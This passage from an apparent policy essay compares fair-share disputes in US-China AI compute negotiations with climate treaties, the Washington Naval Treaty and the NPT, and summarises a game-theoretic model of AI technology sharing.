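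Cases where the two explanations predict different results are more informative. The statement on military decisions gave the two countries little to divide, but compliance is very hard to check. An outsider cannot tell whether an officer really considered a strike or just clicked to approve a computer's recommendation. The presidents agreed anyway, which shows that states can make some promises without verification. But both armed forces probably want their commanders in charge, so each government may have promised only what it already intended to do.

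The tariff cuts are easy to check and cover equal amounts of trade on both sides, yet the two governments had still not completed them after the Shenzhen meeting. Tariffs differ from AI, and trade talks can stall for many reasons, but the delay suggests that being able to check a deal is not enough to get it completed when it affects money and jobs.

Trump gave some direct evidence about motives in September, when he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership in AI. He did not complain that the burden would be unfair. If he meant what he said, he saw more to gain from continuing to race than from new limits, which fits the interest explanation. One remark cannot reveal a government's whole reasoning, but the interest explanation is the simplest one for American reluctance in 2026.

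The evidence about China is more ambiguous. Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few of the H200 chips that the United States lets them buy. Someone who cares about fairness might refuse a useful product because a rival sets humiliating terms. But a government that feared losing access to foreign chips, or wanted to support its own chipmakers, would also turn the chips down. Bessent said that China was trying to build up its own supply.

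The meetings do not show whether a dispute over shares would have prevented agreement on a limit on compute or speed, because neither government is known to have offered one. The Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026), written after the May meeting, predicts that future talks will limit risks without resolving the core conflicts.

The incident channel may soon provide a better test, because any definition of an incident will burden one side more. If the definition covers dangerous behaviour by any frontier model, even inside a company, the United States will probably have more to report, because it has more such models. If it covers misuse of published weights, China may have more to report. A disagreement over the definition would be a smaller form of the dispute over who bears the safety burden.

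### Inspection is also a burden to share

Limits on compute would require much more checking than a hotline does. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) concludes that verification is probably feasible for many agreements, even if states needed it very soon, but would take substantial political will. Inspectors could start counting chips immediately if governments let them into data centres. Less intrusive methods, such as chips that report their own location, need more work to prevent tampering. Most of the methods in the paper would take years to develop.

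Governments can therefore check compliance soon if they accept more intrusive inspections, but these would harm some governments more than others. In the 16-unit example, suppose the leader loses 3 units from inspections, because it has more secrets to lose, and the follower loses 1. If they split the gains from the agreement equally, with 10 units for the leader and 6 for the follower, inspections would leave them with 7 and 5. The leader would then gain only 1 unit compared with racing, while the follower would gain 3. The leader could ask for 11 units instead of 10, so that each gains 2. The follower could reply that both sides accept the same inspections, so neither owes the other compensation.

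An argument about verification may therefore really be about shares. A state that refuses inspectors may be planning to cheat, but it may also be protecting legitimate secrets or objecting that it would lose more than its rival. Outsiders can't tell these motives apart, and a suspicious rival is likely to assume that the state plans to cheat.

Verification can also conflict with developing countries' demand for wider access to compute. Scher and Thiergart point out that concentrating compute in fewer countries, for example through export controls, makes it easier to monitor because fewer governments have to cooperate. An agreement that kept compute concentrated for this reason would require developing countries to give up access so that the United States and China could trust each other.

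Some technical methods would have similar effects. One proposal would limit how much data can pass between small groups of chips. A data centre could then run models for users but could not efficiently combine its chips to train a large one. This would help inspectors a great deal and hardly affect a country that only wants to run existing models, but it could seriously restrict India, which wants to develop its own. Inspectors might also have to monitor fairly small sites, because a state could spread a secret training run across many of them. A university with a few thousand chips might then need security cameras and detailed records even though it had never come close to building a frontier model.

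Bias can also affect how people judge the results of an inspection. In a 1954 study described by Babcock and colleagues, students at Princeton and Dartmouth watched a rough football game between their universities and counted the fouls. Students from each university counted more fouls by the opposing team than that team's own students did. Governments might show the same bias when they read unclear evidence about a data centre. A count of chips leaves less room for bias than a judgment about whether a research project is dangerous.

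Procedure may matter as much as the technology. *Social-psychology, equity and climate change negotiations* (2023) suggests that people care especially about fair procedures when they mistrust each other or cannot easily compare their contributions. Talks on AI meet both conditions. China might accept inspections by a team that both sides had chosen but refuse the same inspections by Americans. It would be refusing both because it distrusted the inspectors and because it objected to unequal treatment, and no evidence could fully separate these two reasons.

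### What would favour each explanation

The clearest evidence for the fairness explanation would be a government turning down a real gain when compliance was easy to check. Suppose reliable inspections were in place and the follower refused 6 units offered as "half the gain from cooperation" but later accepted the same 6 units under a rule based on population. Its material gain would not have changed, so its objection must have been to the principle. The test would be cleaner if the rule applied only once, because otherwise the follower might have refused because of what it could lose under the principle later.

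The fairness explanation would also gain support if a government kept defending a principle that no longer benefited it. If China overtook the United States in compute and still argued for equal ceilings, its belief in equality would look sincere. If it switched to defending historical shares, its earlier argument would look more like a cover. The United States would face the same test if it fell behind.

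The interest explanation would gain support if better verification quickly led to a deal with very unequal shares. For example, engineers might develop a cheap, secure way to locate chips, and the two governments might then sign a limit that left the United States with 72% of the world's compute and China with 10%. That would suggest distrust had been the obstacle. If the governments instead began a long argument about the percentages, as American and Soviet negotiators did once satellites could count missiles, the lack of verification would have been hiding a dispute over shares.

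A serious AI accident could show whether doubt about the danger had been the main obstacle to agreement. If both governments soon accepted a speed limit on AI development, with the same inspectors and the same shares they had rejected before, neither unfairness nor distrust would have been enough to stop them once they were afraid.

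## What climate negotiations show about differentiated duties

Governments have argued about fair shares in climate talks for more than thirty years. Those talks provide the longest record of common but differentiated responsibilities, the principle behind the call for lighter duties for developing countries in AI agreements. Supporters say poorer countries would not have joined climate agreements on other terms. Critics say the principle excuses countries whose emissions are too large to ignore.

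### The lists of 1992

Governments wrote the principle of differentiated duties into climate law in the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (1992). They noted in the preamble that "the largest share of historical and current global emissions" came from developed countries, and that developing countries' share would grow. They agreed to act "in accordance with their common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities", with developed countries taking the lead.

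The 1992 UN climate convention refers to countries' "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities". The phrase gives two reasons for some countries to do more: they caused the problem, and they can pay. In 1992 both reasons applied to roughly the same countries, so negotiators listed them. Annex I named the industrialised countries, including the former Soviet bloc, which were to aim to return their emissions to 1990 levels. Annex II named the richer ones among them, which also had to help pay other countries' costs. Everyone else had only general duties, and how far developing countries carried these out would "depend on" whether the rich ones delivered money and technology.

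The lists had no rule for moving a country that grew richer or dirtier, and adding one required its consent. Qatar and Singapore therefore stayed off Annex I while much poorer Ukraine was on it. Emissions moved even faster than incomes. Annex I countries produced about two-thirds of the world's carbon dioxide from fossil fuels in 1990 and about one-third in 2023. The Global Carbon Project, a research network that tracks emissions, gives figures from which one can work out these approximate shares:

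| Share of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels | 1990 | 2023 | All emissions up to 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 23% | 13% | 24% |
| European Union (27 current members) | 17% | 7% | 17% |
| China | 11% | 31% | 15% |
| India | 3% | 8% | 3% |

By 2023, a treaty that put no limit on China would have left out almost a third of global emissions. But Chinese officials could still defend the lists, because the United States had emitted much more over time (last column) with a quarter of China's population.

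### Kyoto and the Senate's condition

In Berlin in 1995, governments agreed to negotiate new limits for Annex I countries and none for developing ones. The U.S. Senate responded with *S. Res. 98* (1997), which it passed five months before the Kyoto conference that was to settle the limits. Senators resolved that the United States should not sign an agreement that limited developed countries' emissions unless it also set "new specific scheduled commitments" for developing countries in the same period, or any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy. The vote was 95 to 0, according to the U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 105th Congress* (1997). The resolution did not bind the president, but ratifying a treaty takes a two-thirds vote of the Senate.

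The first condition left room for a deal in principle, because it would have allowed developing countries to "limit or reduce" emissions. A Chinese promise to slow the growth of its emissions might have been enough to meet it. But China and other developing countries refused any new commitment, and Fearon's argument about long-lasting agreements may explain why. A small first limit would have constrained them little in itself, but by accepting it they would have conceded that they could be capped, and later talks would have started from that concession.

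The senators also predicted that developing countries' emissions would overtake those of the rich countries as early as 2015. It happened before 2010, mainly because of China.

At Kyoto in December 1997, the United States and 39 other industrialised nations accepted legally binding emissions targets, with the American target set at 7% below the 1990 level, according to the Congressional Record (1998). American emissions had already risen by about a tenth since 1990, so meeting the target would have required a cut of around 15% from their level at the time. President Clinton's government signed the protocol but never sent it to the Senate, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001, objecting to its cost and to its exemption of countries such as China and India.

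Kyoto failed both of the Senate's conditions, so the episode doesn't show which mattered more. Even if China had accepted a limit, senators could have voted against the treaty because of its cost.

Countries that accepted emissions caps at Kyoto agreed on unequal ones. The European Union took a joint target of 8% below 1990 levels and divided it among its members, so that Germany had to cut its emissions by 21% while Portugal could increase its own by 27%. EU members already shared a budget and courts and often bargained over many subjects at once, so a country that did badly on emissions could hope to do better on something else.

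### The arithmetic of Copenhagen

Governments met in Copenhagen in 2009 to agree on what would follow Kyoto's first round of targets. Developed countries wanted limits on all large emitters, and developing countries wanted to keep Kyoto's division between the two groups.

The journalist Mark Lynas, who attended the final talks as an adviser to the Maldives, reported that China insisted on deleting rich countries' promise to cut their own emissions by 80% by 2050. The German chancellor, Angela Merkel, reportedly asked why rich countries couldn't even mention their own targets. Lynas was not a neutral witness, because he was working for a government that wanted strong targets. China did, however, have an understandable reason to object.

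The draft also contained a goal of halving the world's emissions. Suppose the world emitted 100 units in 1990, 66 from developed countries and 34 from developing countries. Halving the total leaves 50 units. If developed countries cut their emissions by 80%, they use about 13 of these, which leaves 37 for developing countries. By 2009, developing countries were already emitting about twice that. Together, the two targets would have limited the emissions of China and other developing countries, where most of the world's people lived, although China was named in neither.

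The United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa then drafted a short accord under which countries would write down whatever they were willing to do. A few states, including Bolivia, Sudan and Venezuela, objected to its content and to the closed meeting that produced it. Because climate conferences decide by consensus, the conference "took note" of the accord instead of adopting it.

### Paris and the self-set pledge

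The Paris Agreement of 2015 formalized this improvised solution. The United States and China had prepared the way a year earlier with a joint announcement that added a phrase to the old principle. UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement* repeats it, so responsibilities now differ "in the light of different national circumstances", which, unlike a fixed list of countries, can change.

Under the Paris Agreement, each state sets its own pledge, called a nationally determined contribution, and submits a new one every five years. Each new pledge is supposed to go beyond the last and reflect the state's "highest possible ambition". Developed countries "should continue taking the lead", while developing countries are "encouraged to move over time" towards emissions targets that cover their whole economies. Support for developing countries "shall be provided".

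The choice between "shall" and "should" nearly stopped the Paris Agreement. On the last day, American negotiators found that the draft said developed countries "shall" take the lead with emission targets. They insisted on "should", because a binding target would probably have needed the Senate's approval. The change allowed President Obama to join on his own authority, but his successor could leave the same way.

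More than 190 parties joined the Paris Agreement. They have a legal duty to submit pledges but not to achieve them, as Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* explains. The system relies on political pressure, which can be weak because a government that criticises another's failure draws attention to its own.

The governments also had to explain why their first pledges were fair, and most gave no formula. The most common argument was that the country produced only a small share of the world's emissions. That is true of nearly every country, so if all of them acted on it, little would be done to cut emissions. In talks on AI, every government except those of the United States and China could make the same argument about its share of the world's compute.

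### One country, five fair targets

Researchers have worked out what the main principles would require. In 2017, Robiou du Pont, Jeffery and colleagues, in *Equitable mitigation to achieve the Paris Agreement goals*, started with scenarios that would probably keep warming below 2°C and divided the allowed emissions among countries by five formulas:

- ability to pay, so that countries with higher income per person cut more;
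- equal emissions per person, reached gradually;
- equal emissions per person over time, so that countries with high past emissions get less now;
- a combination of past emissions and income, known as Greenhouse Development Rights;
- historical shares.

The scenarios cut the world's emissions by 5% between 2010 and 2030, but the cuts for individual countries varied enormously with the formula.

| Change in emissions, 2010 to 2030 | Harshest formula | Average of five | Mildest formula |
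|---|---|---|---|
| United States | −66% | −44% | −5% |
| European Union | −62% | −38% | −5% |
| China | −59% | −27% | +6% |

An American government could therefore find a principle to support almost any target between a trivial cut and a drastic one. China could defend either cutting its emissions by more than half or letting them grow. China's actual pledge was weaker than all five formulas required, while India's met two of them and the EU's met three.

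The United States would have to cut emissions least under historical shares, which require every country to cut by the same 5% as the world. Robiou du Pont and colleagues note that no government officially defends that rule for the climate, although many developed countries follow it in practice. Few governments want to say that they deserve more because they polluted more. The United States can more easily defend historical shares of compute in public, because people admire building data centres more than burning coal.

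The study found that if the G8 group of large industrialised countries and China adopted their average cuts across the formulas, and other countries met their most ambitious pledges, the world would be on course for 2°C. But averaging is not a neutral compromise, because the result depends on which formulas are included. Leaving out historical shares would raise the average American cut from 44% to about 54% and the Chinese one from 27% to about 33%. Negotiators who could not agree on one formula might have just as much trouble agreeing on which ones to average.

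A country's fair share also depends on where the calculation starts. Most studies let each country begin at its present emissions and move gradually towards its fair level. Robiou du Pont, Dekker and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of emissions allocations and ambition assessments immediately based on equity*, argue that this rewards countries for past inaction, and does so again each time researchers update the calculation. When they applied principles of responsibility and capability immediately, the allowances for the United States, Canada and Australia fell below zero before 2035. No country can cut its domestic emissions that far so quickly, so these three would have to pay for cuts elsewhere.

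*Navigating the black box of fair national emissions targets* (Dekker, Hof and colleagues, 2025) compares how the choice of fairness principle, scientific uncertainties and global strategy affect a country's emissions allowance. The choice of principle has a large effect over the next few years, while the temperature goal and the treatment of other greenhouse gases matter more later. Better climate science would therefore do little to settle the immediate dispute over fair shares. The fair shares in the study imply international transfers of between $0.5 trillion and $7.4 trillion in 2030 alone, and even the lowest figure is more than governments have promised.

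### From 100 billion dollars to 300 billion

At Copenhagen, developed countries promised to mobilise $100 billion a year for developing countries by 2020. According to the OECD, whose members include most of the donors, they first reached that target in 2022, with about $116 billion.

Developing countries disputed even that, because most of the public money was loans. If Germany lends Kenya $100 million for a wind farm and Kenya repays it with interest, the OECD counts the full $100 million, just as it would for a gift. The charity Oxfam estimated the real value of the support at about a third of the official figure or less. The promise had never defined what counted, so both sides could claim to be right.

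In Baku in 2024, developing countries asked for $1.3 trillion a year in climate finance. The agreement set a goal of at least $300 billion a year by 2035, with developed countries "taking the lead", and called on everyone to work towards the larger figure. An Indian delegate called the document "little more than an optical illusion". The new goal is three times the $100 billion goal set in 2009, but if prices rise by 2.5% a year, it will be worth only about 1.6 times as much in real terms.

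The dispute over who should pay also brought back the 1992 lists. Developed countries wanted contributions from China and the Gulf states, which were now large emitters or very rich. The agreement only encourages developing countries to contribute voluntarily. The Paris Agreement had stopped basing emission pledges on the lists, but in practice the countries that were rich in 1992 still owe the money.

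Governments also never divided the total among the donors, although the 1992 convention mentions "appropriate burden sharing" among them. If one donor stops paying, as the United States now has, no rule determines who should make up the difference.

### The climate regime in 2026

The United States left the Paris Agreement on 27 January 2026 and is due to leave the 1992 convention in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026). The Senate had approved the convention, but that did not secure American membership permanently.

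In November, for the second year running, the Trump administration sent no delegation to the annual UN climate conference, held this time in Antalya, Turkey. It has also stopped paying to help vulnerable countries cope with climate change, according to *The U.S. Quit Global Climate Talks* (Gelles and Friedman, 2026). American opposition politicians attended anyway and promised that the country would return "with humility" (Volcovici, 2026, *Absent officially, unofficially 'America is all in' at COP31*).

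The other 197 nations kept talking but could not agree on a main political text. According to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026), the EU, the UK and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected it in the final hours because it lacked clear language on curbing fossil fuels. Many developing countries complained about the lack of progress on finance, including indecision over a proposed $120 billion target for adapting to climate change.

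Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the European Union instead. Writing for the Third World Network, an advocacy group that supports developing countries' positions, they say that many of those countries would have accepted the text despite its weak provisions on finance. Both accounts put rich European countries and poor island states on the same side. Rising seas gave them a common interest that the old division between developed and developing countries did not reflect.

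Countries still agreed on less ambitious matters. Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock* reported that they settled 36 agenda items and that about 80 countries joined a voluntary goal for switching to electricity.

The pledges remain too weak to meet the goal of keeping warming "well below" 2°C. Even if countries other than the United States keep theirs, the world will warm by 2.6°C this century, according to a UN report described by Harlan (2026) in *U.S. Is an Outlier Among Rich Nations in Slowing Climate Progress*. That is more than the UN expected a year earlier, largely because the United States abandoned its pledge.

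### Did differentiation bring states in or let them off?

Broad membership is the best evidence for the principle of differentiated duties. Nearly every country joined the 1992 convention and the Paris Agreement, and the others stayed when the United States withdrew. Poor countries had a reasonable objection to equal duties, since many of their people had no electricity, and they probably would not have joined a treaty that ignored this objection.

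The Paris Agreement has nearly universal membership, but joining required very little of most states. The Kyoto Protocol also had nearly universal membership, because most of its members had no emissions targets. Whether differentiation worked depends on whether the few states that emit the most did more than they would have done anyway.

The lists gave China a long exemption. It had no binding limit between 1992 and 2015, and its emissions nearly quadrupled in that period. But China might have refused a limit even without the principle. In 1992 the average American emitted about nine times as much as the average Chinese person, so the Chinese government would have had a good argument for refusing an equal cap.

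The exemption could have ended sooner if the 1992 convention had moved each country to the stricter list once its emissions per person passed the world average. China would have crossed that line around 2006, nearly ten years before Paris. The rule would still have differentiated between rich and poor countries, and the US Senate would have known at what point China would face stricter duties. China might have refused, but in 1992 that point was far off and uncertain, so the rule would have been easier to accept than a cap in 1997. Much of the delay that critics blame on differentiation therefore came from using fixed lists.

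The American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement is harder to blame on the lists. Paris gave the United States most of what the Senate had asked for in 1997, since China made a pledge for the same period and the United States could set its own target. President Trump left anyway, complaining in 2017 that China could keep increasing its emissions for 13 years. He could have weakened the American pledge without leaving, so unfair shares do not explain his decision. Interests explain it better, because he wanted more fossil fuel production and saw little danger in warming.

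Differentiation was thus most effective at bringing in states that had little to give up. It did not keep the United States in, and it was not enough by itself to get China to accept an emissions cap, though the flexible version of 2015 did lead China to make an economy-wide pledge.

### What carries over to AI

Historical responsibility is the part of the climate argument that applies least well to AI. Carbon dioxide from a Victorian factory is still warming the planet, whereas a model trained in 2020 causes no comparable harm today. The closest parallel is a dangerous model whose weights anyone can download, because nobody can withdraw the copies.

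AI compute is also newer. If the world's stock grows 3.3-fold a year, about 70% of it is less than a year old. Countries' past and present shares therefore differ much less than in climate, where the United States accounts for 24% of all emissions up to 2023 but only 13% of emissions in that year. Negotiators could base duties on what each country has now and avoid the dispute over past responsibility, one of the bitterest in climate talks. The complaint that American companies grew without limits would remain, but it is about unfair advantage rather than damage.

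For now, the same few countries bear the most responsibility and are most able to pay, as in 1992. But if a treaty listed today's frontier states by name, the list could become as outdated in five years, the time between two Paris pledges, as the climate lists did in two decades. At the current growth rate, the world's compute would multiply almost 400 times in those five years.

Fewer states also matter in AI than in climate. China and the United States produce about 44% of carbon dioxide emissions but have received about 82% of AI compute since 2022. A climate deal between the two would leave out more than half of emissions, while an AI deal could cover most compute. Near-universal membership, the main achievement of differentiation, therefore matters less for AI at first. Two states can also bargain without the veto that climate conferences give every participant.

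A small economy can produce only limited emissions, but it could host a frontier model. Exempting small states from an AI agreement would therefore be riskier than exempting them from a climate agreement if developers moved there to escape the limits. Poor countries also need exemptions less for AI than for climate. They had to burn more fuel to give people electricity, but a clinic in Malawi can use a good model without Malawi having the right to train a dangerous one.

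Military power is the most serious difference between climate and AI negotiations. A country that cuts emissions faster than its rivals may pay more for energy, but it also gets cleaner air and perhaps a profitable solar industry. Such benefits probably explain much of what governments pledged in Paris. Some AI safeguards also benefit those who adopt them. A company gains, for example, by selling a model that doesn't leak its customers' data. But a country that slows frontier development while a rival keeps going may end up with a weaker army. Governments free to choose their own AI pledges would probably include the safeguards that benefit them and leave out limits on frontier development.

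The dispute over climate finance carries over to AI with few changes. If leading states promise compute in exchange for cooperation, developing countries will want to know whether discounted access to a chatbot counts the same as a donated chip, who makes up the shortfall if a donor leaves, and whether a country that becomes rich has to start contributing. Climate negotiators left all three of the equivalent questions about finance open, and developing countries have been arguing over them ever since.

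### Proposals for an AI Paris Agreement

In *AI needs its own Paris Agreement* (Pearls and Irritations, 2026), former Spanish foreign minister Ana Palacio praises the climate treaty's voluntary commitments, regular updates and broad participation, but wants stricter checking for AI. Because the United States and China distrust each other, she would add methods from nuclear arms control, such as independent testing and mandatory incident reports. She would also let political bodies impose consequences on those who ignored their commitments.

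Governments accepted the Paris Agreement partly because it had no such consequences. The United States refused even the word "shall" in front of its target. Palacio's version would be much more useful than a copy of Paris, but it would be harder to join, and she does not explain what would persuade the two leading states to accept it.

Her plan avoids the problem of lists, however, because duties depend on the system, not the country. Narrow tools would face little oversight, while a frontier model that could help with a biological attack would face strict requirements wherever it was built. An Indian company would take on the full duties when its model became dangerous enough, and no conference would have to decide whether India was still a developing country. This works for testing and reporting, but it leaves open how much compute India may have and who pays for its inspectors.

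*Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* is more doubtful about the comparison. It notes that the United States and China may be less willing to limit themselves on AI than on climate, and that the biggest contributors to the danger might stay out of an agreement, as the United States did with Kyoto. It also reports that most experts who compare the two fields favour a scientific body like the climate panel over a treaty. The UN has since created one for AI. The climate panel's experience suggests that such a body can help governments agree on the danger, but the range of fair targets for a single country shows that they can still disagree widely about fair shares.

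In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, Villalobos and Maas consider a framework convention, a treaty that sets out general duties and leaves the details to later agreements called protocols. The 1992 climate convention, which led to the Kyoto Protocol, is one example, and the more successful ozone treaty is another. They warn that many framework conventions have been ineffective, so they recommend a hybrid with a wide scope but specific obligations from the start on matters where states already agree.

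In AI, those matters could include reporting serious incidents and keeping models from helping with biological weapons. Limits on compute would have to wait for a protocol, and the climate record shows that waiting is dangerous. By the time governments negotiated the Kyoto Protocol, developing countries had an exemption to defend, and they saw any change to it as a broken promise. An AI convention that gives some states lighter duties would need to specify from the start when those duties end, while governments still can't be sure which of them the rule will bind first.

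## What other treaties show about trading access for restraint

Climate negotiators mostly attracted poorer countries by asking less of them. In other treaties, one side accepts a limit or shares something it controls in return for technology, money or security. Five such treaties have had very different results.

### Three Japanese battleships for every five American ones

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were building battleships faster than they could afford. In the Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922, they capped the total tonnage of their largest warships at a ratio of 5:5:3, with smaller shares for France and Italy. According to the reference publisher EBSCO, the ratio roughly matched the strength the three navies already had, so the treaty followed a rule of historical shares.

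Japan's navy wanted 70% of American tonnage, which its planners considered the minimum for defeating a fleet that had crossed the Pacific. But American codebreakers were reading the Japanese government's instructions to its delegates, and learned that the delegates could accept 60% if necessary. The American negotiators held out for 60% and got it.

In return, the United States promised not to build new bases or strengthen existing ones in the Philippines and on Guam. The military history site Weapons and Warfare calls this the only major American concession. An American fleet attacking Japan would have had to fight thousands of miles from a well-equipped base, which made the smaller Japanese fleet safer near home than one would expect from the ratio. Japan also avoided a naval arms race with a much richer country.

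The limits lasted until the end of 1936. For years Congress would not pay for all the ships the treaty allowed, so Japan's actual ratio was better than three to five. Many Japanese officers still found the treaty ratio humiliating. In 1934 Japan demanded equal ceilings, which Britain and the United States refused. On 29 December Japan gave the required two years' notice that it was ending the treaty. The US Secretary of State, Cordell Hull, expressed "genuine regret" in the US State Department's *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934* (1934), but accepted that any nation had the right not to renew. In Japan the decision caused "great rejoicings", according to the United Press Association's *Denounced by Japan*. The U.S. Naval Institute recounts that American and British leaders were not alarmed because they were convinced they could win a naval race.

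In 1941 Japanese planners calculated that their fleet was about 70% as strong as the American one but would fall to about 30% by 1944, half the treaty ratio of 60% that Japan had rejected. The forecast strengthened the argument for attacking soon.

The unequal ratio helped end the treaty by giving its opponents a grievance that everyone could understand, but it was not the only reason. Japan's army had seized Manchuria in 1931, and a government planning further conquests might have left even an equal treaty.

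Fixing today's shares of compute would give the United States about seven times as much as China, a far more unequal ratio than 5:3. Such a limit would also be easier to break suddenly, because a company can install thousands of chips in weeks, whereas a battleship took about three years to build in a shipyard that was hard to hide.

### Reactors in return for no bombs

The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises five nuclear-weapon states, those that had tested a bomb before 1967, and forbids all other members to acquire one. The United States and the Soviet Union originally wanted little more than the ban. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes how other governments, including the superpowers' own allies, objected to a permanent division between states with nuclear weapons and states without them. Some of these governments had bargaining power because American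 intelligence had judged in 1958 that they could build a bomb within a decade.

The superpowers added two promises. The first was that members would take part in "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge for peaceful nuclear energy, with help from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which also inspects nuclear sites. The second was that the nuclear powers would negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, though the treaty set no deadline.

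The ban has held better than many people expected. About 40 countries have the ability to build nuclear weapons, and nine have done so. Access to reactors is only part of the explanation, because states such as Japan and West Germany also had American protection. The historian Dane Swango doubts that the United States regarded the treaty as a trade, since it also shared nuclear technology with some states that had not joined. Stafford and Trager answer that the other states would not have accepted the treaty without the promise of access, whatever American officials intended.

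India refused to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. China had tested a bomb in 1964, two years after defeating India in a border war, so the treaty would have let China keep its weapons while forbidding India to build any. India tested a nuclear device in 1974 and more in 1998. In 2008, at American urging, the main supplier countries agreed to sell India civilian nuclear technology. This weakened the bargain for countries that had agreed to forgo nuclear weapons in exchange for such access.

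The disarmament promise remains largely unfulfilled. The world's stock of nuclear warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000, but all five recognised nuclear powers still have them. At the treaty's 2026 review conference, they worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft, though they disagreed about much else, according to *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026).

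The conference ended on 22 May without an agreed text, the third in a row to do so. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) names the conflict over Iran as the primary cause, so the failure should not be blamed mainly on the unequal division. The United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never acquire nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, points out that the 2015 and 2022 conferences also each broke down over a single regional issue.

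Iran's complaint still matters for any treaty that trades restraint for access, even though the IAEA's board had found Iran in breach of its obligations. Two nuclear-armed states bombed sites that Iran had placed under inspection. A government deciding whether to admit inspectors to its data centres would want to know whether the inspectors' reports could help someone choose targets.

### How sharing technology might stop an AI race

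Stafford and Trager built a mathematical model to test whether a leader in AI could make a similar trade with a follower. In the model, both states benefit from accumulating AI discoveries, and the leader starts with more of them. At an unknown point, one more discovery produces "transformative AI", which gives the state that reaches it first a lasting benefit and does lasting harm to the other.

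In each round, both states decide whether to pay for research, which may produce a discovery and may also cause an accident that harms both. The leader then decides how much of its knowledge to share. It earns twice as much from a discovery it alone has as from one both states have.

Under the proposed deal, the follower does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it hands over an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If the follower starts researching or the leader stops sharing, the deal ends permanently and they race.

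One of Stafford and Trager's numerical examples shows why each side might agree. A round of research costs 1 unit, accidents cost each state another 0.25 units on average, and the round has a 40% chance of producing a discovery. For a follower that is catching up, a discovery brings 0.45 units in every later round, which is worth about 8.5 units today at the discount rate they use. Each round of research therefore brings the follower about 3.4 units on average for a cost of 1.25, so it would continue even if it had no hope of reaching transformative AI first. The deal gives it discoveries at almost the same rate without that cost, but it must give up its chance of winning.

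The leader could gain about 8.5 units by keeping a discovery to itself, but this would start a race, with more accidents and some risk of losing. If the follower is two discoveries behind, that risk is large enough that the leader keeps the deal. If the follower is three or more behind, the leader feels safe and breaks the deal. If it is only one behind, the follower prefers to race because it has a good chance of overtaking. The deal therefore works only at a gap of two, a pattern Stafford and Trager call the "Goldilocks effect".

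The result depends on how much ordinary discoveries are worth. If they are worth little, a follower that is far behind drops out of the race even without a deal. If they are worth a great deal, the temptation to break a deal is too strong for one to work at any gap. Higher stakes can make a deal easier. When Stafford and Trager cut the penalty for losing the race from 4 units a round to 1, the leader no longer had enough to fear and would not share at any gap.

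The leader could also pay the follower to stop, but the gap would then grow with every discovery. Once the follower was too far behind to race, the leader could stop paying, and a follower that foresaw this might refuse the deal. A single large payment would also fail, because the follower could take the money and race anyway. Shared technology keeps the follower close enough to threaten a race, which gives the leader a continuing reason to keep its promise. But Stafford and Trager also found cases in which only payments work.

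### What happens when the parties can't see everything

Stafford and Trager first assumed that each state could see what the other was doing. They then changed the model so that the follower could do research in secret, though using its new discoveries or having an accident would expose it. Some followers still gain by cheating, and a leader that expects this will not share its technology. But secret research costs money, and the follower keeps receiving the leader's technology as long as the deal survives. If transformative AI is a long way off, or if accidents are likely or very harmful, the follower does better by staying honest, even though nobody can inspect it.

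In another version, the follower could not see whether the leader had made a discovery, so it could not demand one old discovery for each new one. Instead, the leader had to hand over one discovery each time a set number of rounds had passed, and the follower only had to check whether it had arrived. This can also work, but a leader with bad luck in its research may have nothing left to hand over. The follower can't distinguish this from cheating, so the deal may collapse even though both sides were honest.

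These results hold only under some conditions, and in each version only one state was unable to see what the other was doing. Stafford and Trager expect that real agreements will often need some way to detect large-scale cheating. A leading state might still be able to begin sharing before inspectors can account for every chip, so talks would depend less on technology that may take years to develop.

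The model gives less reason to expect agreement on fair shares. In it, the follower permanently accepts second place, and the leader is certain to reach transformative AI first. Japan rejected that outcome for battleships in 1934, and Chinese commentators reject it for AI today. The model also fixes the exchange rate at one old discovery for each new one. Real governments would have to negotiate that rate, and each could hold out for a better one, as in Fearon's account of bargaining.

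### When shared technology ends up in a weapon

Critics of these trades argue that civilian technology can speed up a weapons programme. Their best example is India's 1974 nuclear test, which used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The reactor used heavy water from the United States.

Studies that Stafford and Trager cite suggest that, in general, countries that receive civilian nuclear help are more likely to pursue weapons. The help may not be the cause, because a government that secretly wants a bomb has an extra reason to ask for a reactor. One of these studies, by the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann, also found that joining the NPT made a country less likely to start a weapons programme. That finding is open to the same doubt, because governments that don't want a bomb are more willing to join. The overall effect of the system therefore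 remains in dispute, as *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* acknowledges.

Rebecca Davis Gibbons, another political scientist whom Stafford and Trager cite, found that most major suppliers responded to India's test by requiring recipients of their help to join non-proliferation agreements, and that this persuaded some states to sign the NPT. Suppliers also became much more reluctant to sell the most dangerous equipment. A typical power reactor uses uranium enriched to about 5%, while a bomb usually needs about 90%, so a country can run a reactor on imported fuel without owning an enrichment plant. Inspectors can also measure nuclear material, and the IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb.

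AI has no such clear separation, since a model that helps a bank find its security flaws can also help an attacker find them. Sharing has a related danger in Stafford and Trager's model. The gap between the two states stays the same, but both move closer to transformative AI, so a follower that leaves the deal after ten years resumes the race from a much more advanced position.

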